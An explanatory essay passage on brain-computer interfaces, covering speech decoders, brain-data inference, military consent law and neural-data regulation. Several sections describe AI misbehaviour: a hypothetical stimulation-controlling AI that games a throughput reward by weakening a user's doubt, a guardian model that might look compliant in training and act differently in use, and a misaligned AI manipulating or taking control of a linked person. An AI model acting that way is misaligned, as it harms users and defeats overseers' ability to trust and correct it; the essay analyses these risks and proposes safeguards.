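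The Davis speech implant used separate stages for sounds, words and sentences. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) describes a single network that converts brain activity directly into sentences. The network combines an encoder trained on recordings from more than one species with a language model that also handles audio. Its word error rate was 10.22 per cent, compared with 24.69 per cent for the previous method of this kind. *BrainWhisperer* (2026) adapts a large speech-recognition model and can produce text in under a tenth of a second.

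The cross-species network also represents attempted and imagined speech in similar ways, so training it on one helps it decode the other. That would help patients who find attempting speech tiring, but it also makes it harder to separate what people try to say from what they only imagine saying.

Decoders can improve without getting larger. *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (2026) reports that a much smaller decoder, with no large pretrained language model, outperformed the end-to-end version of the cross-species network. A small decoder could run on the user's device, so brain recordings would not have to be sent to a company's servers.

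A good decoder can also hide a failing implant. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), a computer scientist, a policy researcher and a law professor, warn that as sensors degrade, AI models may fill in the lost signals with data that do not reflect what the user intends. In the earlier example of "hair" and "air", if the electrodes failed and the network gave both sounds equal probability, the language model's probabilities alone would favour "air" by 50 to 1. The user would still sound fluent, but more of the words would come from the model.

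### What a system can infer by reading

Researchers are also building general-purpose models of brain activity. They hide parts of a recording and train the model to predict what is missing, a method similar to training language models on text. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe one such model, BrainLM, trained on 6,700 hours of functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. It can estimate a person's age, anxiety and post-traumatic stress without the person choosing to express them.

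These models cannot read arbitrary thoughts. One fMRI decoder reconstructs the gist of what someone hears or imagines, but only after hours of training on that person. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, notes that people can defeat the decoder by thinking about something else.

The essay also describes a Stanford study that decoded inner speech from implanted electrodes. To prevent accidental disclosure, the system started decoding only when the participant thought the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang". This safeguard is sensible, but it works only if whoever controls the software leaves it in place.

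Wrong inferences can do as much harm as right ones. Suppose an employer screens 1,000 workers for a condition that 20 of them have, using a decoder that is right 90 per cent of the time. The decoder would flag 18 of the 20, along with 98 healthy people, so about 84 per cent of the workers flagged would be healthy.

Brain areas that plan movement show preparatory activity before a person is aware of deciding to move. A decoder that used this activity could make a robotic arm more responsive, but if it were optimised only for speed, it might start the movement before the user had committed to it.

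### From reading to steering

niplav argues that write access would make it easier for a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with people's, to take control of a person. People have long experience of others trying to manipulate them through speech, but the brain has no comparable defence against manipulation of its neurons. Designers could limit the AI to a few brain regions and a few bits, but that would also make the link less useful.

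Current stimulators are far too crude for this kind of control. DARPA's memory researchers could not reliably strengthen a patient's memory for one category of pictures, let alone implant a political opinion. But causing distress or a seizure would take much less knowledge of how the brain represents ideas.

An AI system with read-only access to a person's brain can't alter brain activity directly, but it can still influence it indirectly through a screen. It could show the person a message, measure the response and choose the next message accordingly. Some consumer headbands already run a mild version of this loop by reading EEG during sleep and responding with sound. niplav gives a subtler example of indirect influence, in which a researcher inspects an AI system's internal workings and the system has arranged them to display something manipulative, such as apparent suffering.

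### A loop that rewards speed

A system that reads and writes brain activity could drift from its user's interests without anyone intending it. In a hypothetical example, a person with an implant reviews proposals from an AI agent. The implant's manufacturer wants to reduce fatigue, so it rewards the AI that controls the stimulation for the number of proposals the person reviews per hour.

1. The implant records brain activity, and the AI estimates how alert the person is.
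2. The AI selects a stimulation setting.
3. The person approves or rejects proposals while the software counts them.
4. The AI makes more use of the settings that led to high counts.

Suppose one setting happens to weaken feelings of doubt. Suppose also that one proposal in ten is bad, that the person approves all the good ones, and that each bad one they approve cancels the value of ten good ones.

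| Per hour | No stimulation | Setting that weakens doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed (the AI's reward) | 20 | 30 |
| Good proposals approved | 18 | 27 |
| Share of bad proposals caught | 80% | 30% |
| Bad proposals approved | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Net value to the user | 18 − 4 = 14 | 27 − 21 = 6 |

The AI's reward rises by half while the value of the work falls by more than half. The AI can find this setting by trial and error, without planning to deceive anyone.

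The user would have trouble noticing, because the stimulation affects the same feelings they would use to judge it. Asking whether they were satisfied might only confirm that they felt confident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that a choice is not the one they made and may even give reasons for it. Recalibration could make the problem worse, because the less doubtful state would become the baseline for a decoder retrained daily on recent activity.

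Researchers have observed several parts of this story, but not the whole loop.

| Part of the story | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Implants adjust stimulation to brain activity | Observed in epilepsy, Parkinson's disease, memory experiments and a patient with depression |
| Stimulation changes mood | Observed over short periods in people with symptoms of depression |
| AI systems exploit badly chosen rewards | Observed in AI systems without a link to the brain |
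| A user comes to feel that an implant is part of them | Reported by a patient with epilepsy |
| Stimulation makes a user approve more bad proposals | Conjecture |
| An AI system discovers this effect and the user does not notice | Conjecture |
| The change in judgement lasts after the device is off | Conjecture |

The epilepsy patient, an Australian woman, had an implant that predicted her seizures. After the company behind it collapsed, she had to have it removed, which she described as "taking away a part of me". Her case is good evidence that people can become deeply attached to an implant, but not that the implant manipulated her.

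A manufacturer could test for drift by including proposals it knows are bad in the user's work and switching the stimulation off on randomly chosen days. If the user caught many more of the bad proposals on days without stimulation, the stimulation would be impairing their judgement, however satisfied they felt.

### Security of implanted devices

Many implants use wireless links and accept software updates, so an attacker might steal brain recordings or change the stimulation. Researchers call this risk "brainjacking" and have discussed it for the deep brain stimulators that treat movement disorders. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* reports that regulators increasingly treat cybersecurity as a core safety requirement for networked medical devices. It describes no actual attack on a patient, so brainjacking is better understood as a known weakness in these devices than a common crime.

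The hardware could also be compromised before it reaches the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that manufacturers increasingly build processors from small modules that come from different suppliers. A tampered module could leak recordings or bias a decoder's output in ways that are hard to detect.

The essay recommends decoding on the device, encrypting any data that leaves it, and keeping a log of updates so that doctors can reverse a bad one. A stimulator should also be able to fall back to fixed, tested settings. These measures would make outside attacks harder but would do little about the loop in the example, where the manufacturer gave the AI its access and chose the reward.

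### Brain data as a guide to human values

The philosopher Robert Long distinguishes three ways BCIs might matter for AI alignment. They could enhance human abilities, merge people with AI, or supply brain data that helps AI systems learn what people value. One objection to enhancement is niplav's argument that a fixed gain soon loses its value as AI improves. Brain data could help without making anyone faster or cleverer, and it requires only read access.

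In the simplest version, an AI system proposes outcomes, a BCI measures how a person reacts to each, and the system pursues those with the best reactions. Developers already train AI systems on people's stated preferences. A common method gives each outcome a score r, chosen so that the probability of a person preferring A to B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Brain activity might reveal more, such as whether someone found a proposal funny, disgusting or worrying, or approved of it only reluctantly. But a questionnaire could ask about each of these reactions, so brain data would add information only if it revealed something people could not or would not report.

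The method also assumes that people have stable scores. Suppose someone's reactions favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, all equally strongly. No scores can fit, because r(A) would have to be higher than r(B), r(B) higher than r(C), and r(C) higher than r(A). The best fit gives all three the same score, so the AI would treat the person as indifferent when they have strong, conflicting reactions.

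niplav doubts that the brain stores final goals separately from habits and from things people want only as a means to something else. A smoker's brain may respond strongly to a cigarette even though the smoker wants to quit. More electrodes would measure the craving better, but they would not settle whether the AI should serve the craving or the wish to quit. People usually settle such conflicts over time, by reflecting, talking to others and making commitments.

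This is a serious objection to reading values directly from the brain, but a weaker one to using brain data as one clue among several. Inconsistent preferences also cause trouble for AI systems that learn from text or ratings. Brain signals could still be useful if they showed when an answer was hasty or uncertain.

Researchers could test this by asking people to judge the same moral dilemmas twice, a month apart. If brain activity in the first session predicted people's second answers better than their first answers and stated confidence did, it would contain useful information about their lasting values. If it mostly reflected their mood that day, it would be a poor guide for a powerful AI system.

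The decoder must also learn which brain activity means approval, usually from what people say or do, so it may repeat the errors that brain data was supposed to correct. A live reward signal adds another danger, because an AI system rewarded for signs of approval has an incentive to produce them by any available means. If the system has write access, stimulating the brain might be the easiest way to do this.

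*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* summarises a workshop whose participants considered live reward signals, large-scale measurement of well-being, extracting human knowledge from brain data, and emulating whole brains in software. They judged that the approaches most likely to help alignment were also the least feasible and the slowest, and might arrive after human-level AI. These were quick judgements, since the workshop lasted two hours. The organisers ranked the costs themselves because nobody joined the group that was meant to do it.

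### Whether merging presupposes alignment

niplav also argues that merging with an AI system is safe only if the system is already aligned. A misaligned system has goals that conflict with those of its human partner. If the partner can change its plans, a system that single-mindedly pursues its goals has a reason to remove or influence that person, and a brain link may give it the means. If the system is aligned, on the other hand, people do not need the merge to make it safe. Carl Shulman made the same point in a comment that one of niplav's readers quotes, writing that the idea "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with".

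Musk's answer is that the AI would feel like part of the person. The writer Tim Urban, who interviewed him, came to believe that a user would think "I got it" when the AI solved a problem, just as people say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry". But this feeling would not show who is in control, since the user in the invented loop also experienced the altered judgements as their own. niplav adds that the comparison with the brain fails because the limbic system is not a cleverer planner with different goals from the cortex.

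A better reply is that people could merge with something that has no goals of its own, so they wouldn't have to control an independent, more capable agent. One of niplav's readers quotes a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, which suggests that an artificial extension built like the brain might gradually integrate with it and leave the person's values intact. niplav considers a related design in which people do the long-term planning and AI systems handle only short tasks.

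This reply shows that merging does not always require alignment to be fully solved first. However, nobody knows how to build the brain-like extension, and Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that even small differences from the brain could change a person's values. Dividing the planning is easier to imagine, but people would be the slowest part of the system, and competitors might leave them out. The argument is therefore very strong against merging as a rescue from a hostile superhuman AI, but much weaker against using BCIs to give better feedback to limited systems that already mostly cooperate.

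### Lasting authoritarian control

A government could also use BCIs to control people. Rafferty (2021) argues that they could make dictatorships almost permanent. A state could read brain activity to identify opponents who hide their views, and stimulate the brain to punish disloyal thoughts or create loyal feelings. A rebellion might then never start, and nuclear weapons would protect the regime from invasion.

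Rafferty's larger worry is that countries could fall into this condition but never leave it. Suppose that in each half-century a democracy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a democracy. In the long run, the share of democracies, D, settles where the two flows balance:

0.1 × D = 0.2 × (1 − D), so D = 2/3

If BCIs made it impossible for dictatorships to become democracies again, only about 35 per cent of today's democracies would survive for 500 years, and eventually none would. If dictatorships kept even a 2 per cent chance of recovery, about a sixth of countries would be democracies in the long run. That would still be a terrible outcome, but the conclusion that democracy would disappear entirely depends on control being perfect.

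Perfect control is a strong assumption, because rulers die and the officials who operate the implants could turn on one another. The state would also have to implant precise devices in most of the population, whereas Neuralink had implanted a few dozen people by late 2026. Speech and memory implants still have to be fitted to each patient, and decoders of inner thoughts have relied on people's cooperation.

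A cruder system could do harm much sooner. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that employers, insurers or states might pressure people to accept neural monitoring in the name of safety or productivity. Even an unreliable headset could intimidate workers or prisoners who believed it detected disloyalty.

Rafferty suggests that electromagnetic pulses or cyberattacks might disable implants and free their users. Both would also threaten people who depend on implants to speak or to control seizures. Stronger security against cyberattacks would protect users from criminals, but it would also protect a dictator's control of the devices.

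### Building the safer devices first

Advocates of "differential neurotechnology development" want to build the most beneficial and protective devices before the dangerous ones arrive. Rafferty considers a version that would encourage good nonsurgical consumer devices that mainly read the brain, in the hope that people would see less reason to get implants. DARPA's proposed optical programme, Firefox, would produce roughly this kind of technology, though for different reasons.

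Rafferty doubts that the strategy would be reliable, because successful headsets might increase demand for more powerful implants. A cheap device that reads the brain well would also make surveillance easier, even though it would make stimulation less necessary. Decoding on the device, a physical off switch and a mental passphrase would therefore need to be ready before such a device, or at least at the same time. Developers can work on these safeguards now, and patients would benefit from them even if healthy people never adopted BCIs.

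### A duty of loyalty to the user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that AI systems in BCIs should owe their users fiduciary duties, like those that doctors and lawyers owe to patients and clients. The law imposes such duties when one party has power over another who cannot easily check how that power is used. A BCI user is in that position because they cannot see how the decoder interprets their brain activity and may have no time to stop it from acting.

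The duty of loyalty would forbid the system from putting profit or a third party ahead of the user. The duty of care would require thorough testing and monitoring, including for slow changes in the user's brain. Confidentiality would limit what data leaves the device. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this could work better than treating all brain data as equally sensitive, because low-resolution EEG may reveal little more than other personal data.

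To put these duties into practice, they would add a second AI system, a "guardian model", that checks each action or data transfer before it happens. For example, if the decoder detected preparation for a movement, the guardian could allow the arm to become more responsive but not to move until the user consciously intended it. In the invented loop, a guardian could block any setting that raised speed while the user caught fewer errors.

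However, the guardian would need a reliable measure of the user's interests, and it would receive much of the same ambiguous brain activity as the decoder. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that it might learn to look compliant during training and behave differently in use, and that developers could weaken it under financial pressure. They therefore want independent inspections, legal penalties and a right for users to overrule the system. The random days without stimulation would give inspectors evidence that does not depend on the guardian's own reports.

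An AI system's loyalty to its user is easiest to define when the user chose the device for their own benefit. A soldier's BCI would belong to the army, which has its own goals. An AI system loyal to the soldier might have to withhold signs of fear or fatigue from a commander, even if the army had installed the system to detect them.

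## Soldiers' consent, mental privacy and the law

A patient who agrees to a BCI can usually change their mind without losing their job. This is harder for a soldier, because the military controls their promotion, housing and medical care, and can imprison them for disobeying a lawful order. US rules protect soldiers fairly well while a device is experimental, but much less well once it becomes standard equipment.

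### Consent under command

The U.S. Code's *Limitation On Use Of Humans As Experimental Subjects* bars the Pentagon from paying for research on people who have not given informed consent in advance. A legal representative can consent for someone else only if the research is intended to benefit that person. The defence secretary can waive the rule for a specific project, but only to develop a medical product the armed forces need, and only if the project may directly benefit the subject. A trial that put implants in healthy pilots to make them faster would have difficulty meeting the last condition.

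Pentagon Instruction 3216.02 forbids superiors from influencing whether their subordinates join a study. The Department of the Air Force's 2024 version of the instruction lists command influence among the conflicts of interest that disqualify people from conducting or overseeing research. For example, a programme manager may not approve a study that he or she supports.

These rules do little about peer pressure. Some special operations troops already use electrical stimulators to stay alert, and a soldier who declines a device in a unit like that may feel they are letting the others down.

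Safeguards have to work before an experiment starts, because a soldier harmed by one has little chance of compensation in court. In 1958 James Stanley, an Army sergeant, volunteered to test protective clothing, and the Army secretly gave him LSD. The Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that he could not sue for damages because his injuries arose from military service.

### From experiment to equipment

During the 1991 Gulf War, the FDA could let the Pentagon give troops unapproved protective drugs without their consent. According to the FDA, Congress gave that power to the president alone in 1998. The relevant section of the U.S. Code covers drugs but not devices, so a president could not use it to impose an experimental implant. Under the U.S. Code's *Emergency use products* (2018), only the president can waive the requirement to tell service members that they may refuse a product authorised for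 emergency use. Such products can include devices, but the emergencies involve threats such as germs, chemicals or radiation, so a BCI is unlikely to qualify.

Some designs in N3, DARPA's nonsurgical programme, pair a device with a substance that regulators might treat as a drug, such as Battelle's injected particles or Rice's gene-carrying virus. DARPA expected its teams to seek permission to test investigational new drugs as well as devices. If regulators did treat the substance as a drug, a president could in principle waive consent for the injection during a military operation, but not for the accompanying headset.

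FDA approval has a much larger effect on whether troops can refuse. In 2004 a federal judge stopped the Pentagon from forcing troops to take an anthrax vaccine because the FDA had not properly approved it against inhaled anthrax. The agency issued a new approval the next year, and the Pentagon later made the vaccine compulsory again for many troops.

A BCI could reach healthy soldiers with even less scrutiny. The law requires consent when the military uses an approved drug for an unapproved purpose, but no equivalent rule covers devices. If the army offered healthy recruits a memory implant approved for brain injury, there might be no such consent requirement. A headset that monitors concentration might need no medical approval at all, and a commander could issue it as ordinary equipment. Courts might well reject an order to undergo brain surgery for enhancement, but they would accept an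 order to wear a headset much more readily.

The U.S. Air Force's doctrine planners already want recommendations on how to fit "enhanced Airmen" into operations and command, along with work on the ethics of enhancement.

Many soldiers may want to refuse a BCI. *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a RAND Corporation study (Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels, 2020), describes a 2018 war game in which technical and military experts used an imagined set of BCI tools in two urban combat scenarios. The experts expected faster communication and control of several machines at once, but the study found that distrust was likely to be high, particularly in the infantry. It recommends testing extensively away from combat and starting with nonsurgical and medical devices. These steps could give soldiers better reasons to accept a BCI without establishing a right to refuse one.

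### What DARPA's ethics safeguards could do

Independent legal and ethical experts advised DARPA while it was planning N3 and agreed to keep advising it during the programme. DARPA did not announce that they could stop an experiment or that their advice had to be published. The agency also required bidders to describe how they would identify and address the ethical and legal implications of their research. These plans had slightly more force than the experts' advice because DARPA could reject a poor one, but each team wrote its own.

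The FDA and the boards that review human research had more power because they could block a trial. DARPA invited federal regulators to take part in N3 from the start, which probably helped teams plan safer studies. But these bodies judge whether a study is safe enough and its volunteers properly informed, not whether the army may later order healthy troops to use the resulting technology.

The teams in TNT, DARPA's nerve-stimulation programme, spent 90 minutes of their first meeting discussing ethics, led by Steven Hyman, a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health. According to Defense One, they asked whether a superior could force subordinates to use the technology, whether genetic tests might predict who would respond to it, and whether employers could use the results to discriminate. Doug Weber, who set up the programme, said his main memory of the session was that "we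 ran out of time".

One TNT team also had an ethicist on its staff, so the subject received some attention beyond the 90 minutes. But only the Pentagon or Congress, not university researchers, could protect soldiers who refused. US law also leaves a gap on genetic tests, because the 2008 act that bars employers from discriminating on genetic grounds does not cover uniformed service members.

Geoff Ling, who ran DARPA's prosthetics work, described a much stronger limit. He told Defense One that colleagues had told him about a "directive" from Congress, whose members "don't want us to build a superperson". His account is second-hand and gives neither the directive's text nor its date. DARPA also openly funded TNT and N3, both meant for healthy troops, so if the directive existed, it was probably narrower than Ling's summary or had little influence by then.

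Justin Sanchez, then in charge of DARPA's biological research, said it was not the agency's mission to define the rules for neural interfaces. He expected the market to shape the technology more than laws would, as companies tried to convince people that their products were worthwhile. Customers can influence a market by refusing to buy, but the army would buy a military BCI, rather than the soldiers who use it.

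### Care after service

A soldier who receives an implant at 25 might live with it for 50 years or more, most of them after leaving the army. Someone would have to replace its batteries, update its software, fix its security flaws and remove it if it failed.

When nobody has secured that care, patients can lose it, as users of Second Sight's Argus II implant did. The implant gave blind people a crude form of vision by stimulating the retina. More than 350 people had received one by the time Second Sight, a California company, ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting it. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that users could not get failed systems repaired. One man whose doctors wanted to give him an MRI scan could not reach the company for safety advice. FDA approval of the Argus II had not guaranteed lasting support.

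The Pentagon may soon face the same problem. A nonprofit consortium it backs has put $2 million into a vision system that links a camera to the brain. James Giordano of the National Defense University, giving his personal view, told Marine Corps Times that service members should know in advance whether they would get continuing care "if things go wrong". Binnendijk and colleagues likewise want the government to plan for BCI users from the first research through veteran care.

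The US Department of Veterans Affairs monitors the pacemakers of nearly 200,000 veterans, and its programme is a useful model for brain implants. But doctors have decades of experience with pacemakers, and brain implants would be harder to maintain. Suppose an army gave implants to 1,000 people aged 25, and each device lasted ten years. Keeping them all working until age 75 would take 4,000 replacement operations, most of them after a typical military career. If the rate of serious complications were 2 per cent, about 80 of these operations would cause one.

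Removing an implant could also cause distress. The Australian woman who lost her epilepsy implant felt that she had lost part of herself, and a veteran might feel the same about an enhancement the army wanted back. The army should therefore decide in advance who owns the implant and set aside money to maintain it even if the manufacturer fails.

### When a decoder gives the wrong order

Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, consider remote control of uncrewed vehicles one of the most probable military uses of BCIs. The kind of decoding error that only spoils a sentence when a BCI produces text could kill someone when the BCI controls an armed drone.

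If a decoder checks once a second whether the operator intends to fire, and wrongly detects that intention in one check out of 10,000, it would give about three false orders in an eight-hour shift of 28,800 checks. If the weapon also required a second, independent confirmation with the same error rate, a false order would get through about once in 3,500 shifts. But the two checks might not be independent, because the same stray thought could trigger both. A physical button would be a better confirmation, though it would remove much of the speed that justified the BCI.

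If the drone killed civilians after a false order, the operator might not be criminally guilty, since war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. An operator who knew that the decoder often made errors and used it anyway would have a weaker defence. A commander could be responsible for using a system with known faults, and the manufacturer for hiding them. The state would still be responsible for what its armed forces did, which matters for compensation, but there might be no individual to punish.

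The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive for the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. Attackers must also call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. A BCI that helped an operator cancel a strike sooner could make this duty easier to meet. If the decoder is less reliable than a button, using it only to cancel attacks and the button to start them would also make most of its errors safer.

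Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and designs that reduce the chance of unintended attacks. Some autonomous weapons need an additional review by senior officials. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A BCI-controlled weapon has a human operator, so it might avoid the senior review even if it sometimes fired when the operator had not decided to. The Pentagon could close this gap by applying the same review to any weapon that fires on a command decoded from brain activity.

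Stimulation would make responsibility harder to assign. Hyman warned that stimulating one brain circuit would almost certainly affect others involved in "social and moral emotions", with unpredictable effects on how people fight. Even if a decoder correctly read a soldier's intention to fire, the device might have weakened the reluctance that would otherwise have stopped them.

Investigators would want the brain recordings to find out what happened. The recordings might help clear an operator whose decoder had misfired, but they could also expose fear, doubt or illness unrelated to the attack.

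### The Air Force and Neurable

Brain monitoring will probably reach ordinary troops long before BCI-controlled weapons do. In January, Sternstein (2026) reported in *AI-powered military neurotech* that the Air Force had begun a $1.2 million project with Neurable, which sells $500 headphones with fabric EEG sensors. The headphones estimate concentration from brain waves and signal when the wearer should take a break. The military version would put similar sensors in helmets or hearing protection.

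The researchers plan to compare people's brain activity with their performance under different conditions, for example how well they remember things with and without enough sleep. They want to alert service members to significant changes in their brain signals so that they can learn to adjust. Adam Molnar, one of Neurable's founders, expected to finish development within two years.

A warning that a pilot is dangerously tired could save lives. Neurable has also tested its sensors on people exposed to explosive blasts. In *Real-Time Brain Health Monitoring During Blast Overpressure Using EEG Integrated Hearing Protection*, Howell-Munson, Piper and colleagues report that the sensors can detect signs of cumulative strain on the brain. They all work for Neurable, so an independent test would be valuable. These records could help an injured veteran prove a claim for care, but could also end a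 soldier's career.

The dispute is mostly about who may use the data. Giordano wants the data used only for the wearer's own wellbeing, with continuing consent and no penalty for opting out. Sean Pauzauskie is a neurologist at the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data. He fears that superiors could discriminate against people whose brains do not respond to the training. Molnar replies that the feedback is meant to inform the user and that Neurable is "not enforcing neurological conformity".

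They also disagree about security. Molnar says hackers could not make sense of stolen data. William Aue of the Air Force Research Laboratory says the lab removes names during experiments and that the signals are difficult to interpret without its algorithms. Jared Genser, a lawyer who co-founded the Neurorights Foundation, expects better AI to extract more from old recordings and eventually link them to the people whose brains were recorded. He is right that the current difficulty of interpreting the data offers little protection when someone might keep it for decades.

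Anonymity also cannot protect people once the device is in use, because a warning has to reach the right person. Local processing is a better safeguard, and Neurable says its defence products process all data this way. If only the wearer sees the result, commanders cannot misuse it, but they have an obvious reason to want it. Mantellassi and Madziwa describe possible systems that would let commanders monitor troops' brains continuously and choose people for missions based on the results.

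There is a good case for sharing some of this information, since an exhausted pilot endangers other people. The device could report to the unit only whether someone was fit for that shift, and only if tests had shown that its results predicted dangerous errors. The air force could ban using the result in promotion decisions and delete the underlying recordings.

Monitoring could also lead to stimulation. Bioethics Today's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* describes brain monitoring as a prerequisite for enhancement and predicts that the next devices will combine the two. The air force should therefore ask for fresh consent before adding stimulation to a headset that people agreed to wear only for monitoring.

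### Neurotechnology law in late 2026

Most new laws on brain data protect patients and consumers, and the main rules either exclude the armed forces or do not bind them.

| Measure | What it does | Effect for US service members |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, the 1996 US health privacy law | Limits how healthcare providers share medical information | Providers may give it to commanders when the mission requires it |
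| Neural-data laws in California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana | Restrict how companies handle brain data | Protect them as consumers, but do not bind the armed forces |
| MIND Act, a US Senate bill from 2025 | Would order a study of how to regulate neural data | Would create no immediate right to refuse a device |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2025 | Sets ethical standards for governments | Not binding |
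| European Union's AI Act | Bans AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Does not cover purely military systems |

The four state laws were the only ones of their kind in January 2026, according to Marine Corps Times, and they differ in what they cover. California's includes signals from nerves throughout the body, but Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system, so it could miss a wristband like the one Meta sells for controlling its smart glasses. Colorado's protects biological data used to identify people, so a company that only estimated tiredness might argue that the law did not apply.

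Three Democratic senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to study the risks of neural data and recommend rules. A study is a reasonable first step because legislators do not yet understand the technology well, but people would have no new federal protection while it was under way.

UNESCO's member states adopted their recommendation in November 2025. It advises against nonmedical use of neurotechnology in children and against employers using it to monitor productivity, calling for explicit consent and openness. The United States has announced it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, which further weakens the recommendation's influence on the Pentagon.

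The Neurorights Foundation argues that international human rights law does not protect mental privacy. Lawyers could reply that the existing rights to privacy and freedom of thought already cover brain data. Courts have had few chances to decide. Chile added protection for brain activity to its constitution in 2021, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. The ruling is a useful precedent for consumers, but it may be less useful for soldiers, because the former senator had bought the headset himself and could stop wearing it.

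### Competition with China

Advocates of faster military research argue that rivals will press ahead even if democracies hold back. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, urges the United States and its allies to speed up work on brain stimulation. It warns that they could otherwise lose a critical advantage as China's military combines biotechnology with AI.

There is good evidence that China is interested. Binnendijk and colleagues report increasing use of brain-monitoring devices in Chinese factories, public transport, state-owned companies and the military. Mantellassi and Madziwa report that military research institutions in China and the United States have benefited from national brain research programmes. In 2025 the Chinese government published a plan for a globally competitive BCI industry by 2030.

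The evidence that China has better soldiers as a result is much weaker. In 2020 John Ratcliffe, then US director of national intelligence, wrote that China had run tests on members of its armed forces in the hope of enhancing them biologically, but he published no supporting data. In 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted trade with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes, partly over "purported brain-control weaponry". Neither Ratcliffe's claim nor the trade restriction shows that a device worked. Mantellassi and Madziwa consider military neurotechnology to be in its very early stages everywhere, with much of the research still in laboratories. War on the Rocks also concedes that decades of experiments with brain stimulation have not yet produced anything used on the battlefield.

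China has national ethical principles for BCIs. Genser doubts it will follow them, but asks how the American military would differ from any other if it had no standards of its own.

Competition is therefore a strong reason to fund research and find out what a rival could do, but a weak reason to issue devices before anyone has shown that they help. If a BCI gives no advantage, an army that rushes to copy it only harms its own troops. If China produced one that clearly improved performance in combat, the pressure to follow would be much harder to resist, and the rules on consent would matter most then.

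### How a choice becomes compulsory

Competition between individuals can create pressure to get an implant, just as competition between armies can. Suppose 100 pilots apply for 20 places in an elite squadron, and an implant adds five points to every user's test score. Nobody orders them to get one, but a pilot who refuses while the others accept will fall down the ranking. If all 100 accept, the ranking stays the same, and 80 have had brain surgery without getting a place. The squadron might still gain better pilots, so its commanders could rely on everyone having the implant while sincerely calling it voluntary.

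Civilians face similar pressure when employers reward people who use a device. Unlike most soldiers, they can resign at will, but that is little help if every employer in the field expects them to use one. An employer that paid for an implant would also gain power over the employee, who might lose technical support for it along with the job.

Cost would divide people further. The Argus II cost about $150,000, excluding surgery, and a successful enhancement at that price would go mainly to the rich and to people with generous employers. Public funding could widen access, but it would also give people less of an excuse for not having an implant. Those whose health ruled out surgery or whose brains responded poorly would still be at a disadvantage.

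Banning mandatory BCIs would therefore not be enough to protect choice. Employers and armies would also have to offer comparable work to people who decline, and keep brain data out of decisions about pay and promotion. An army could check whether these measures worked by comparing the careers of volunteers and refusers who had similar records before they were offered the device. If the refusers advanced more slowly even in jobs where the device made no difference, the choice would not be free.
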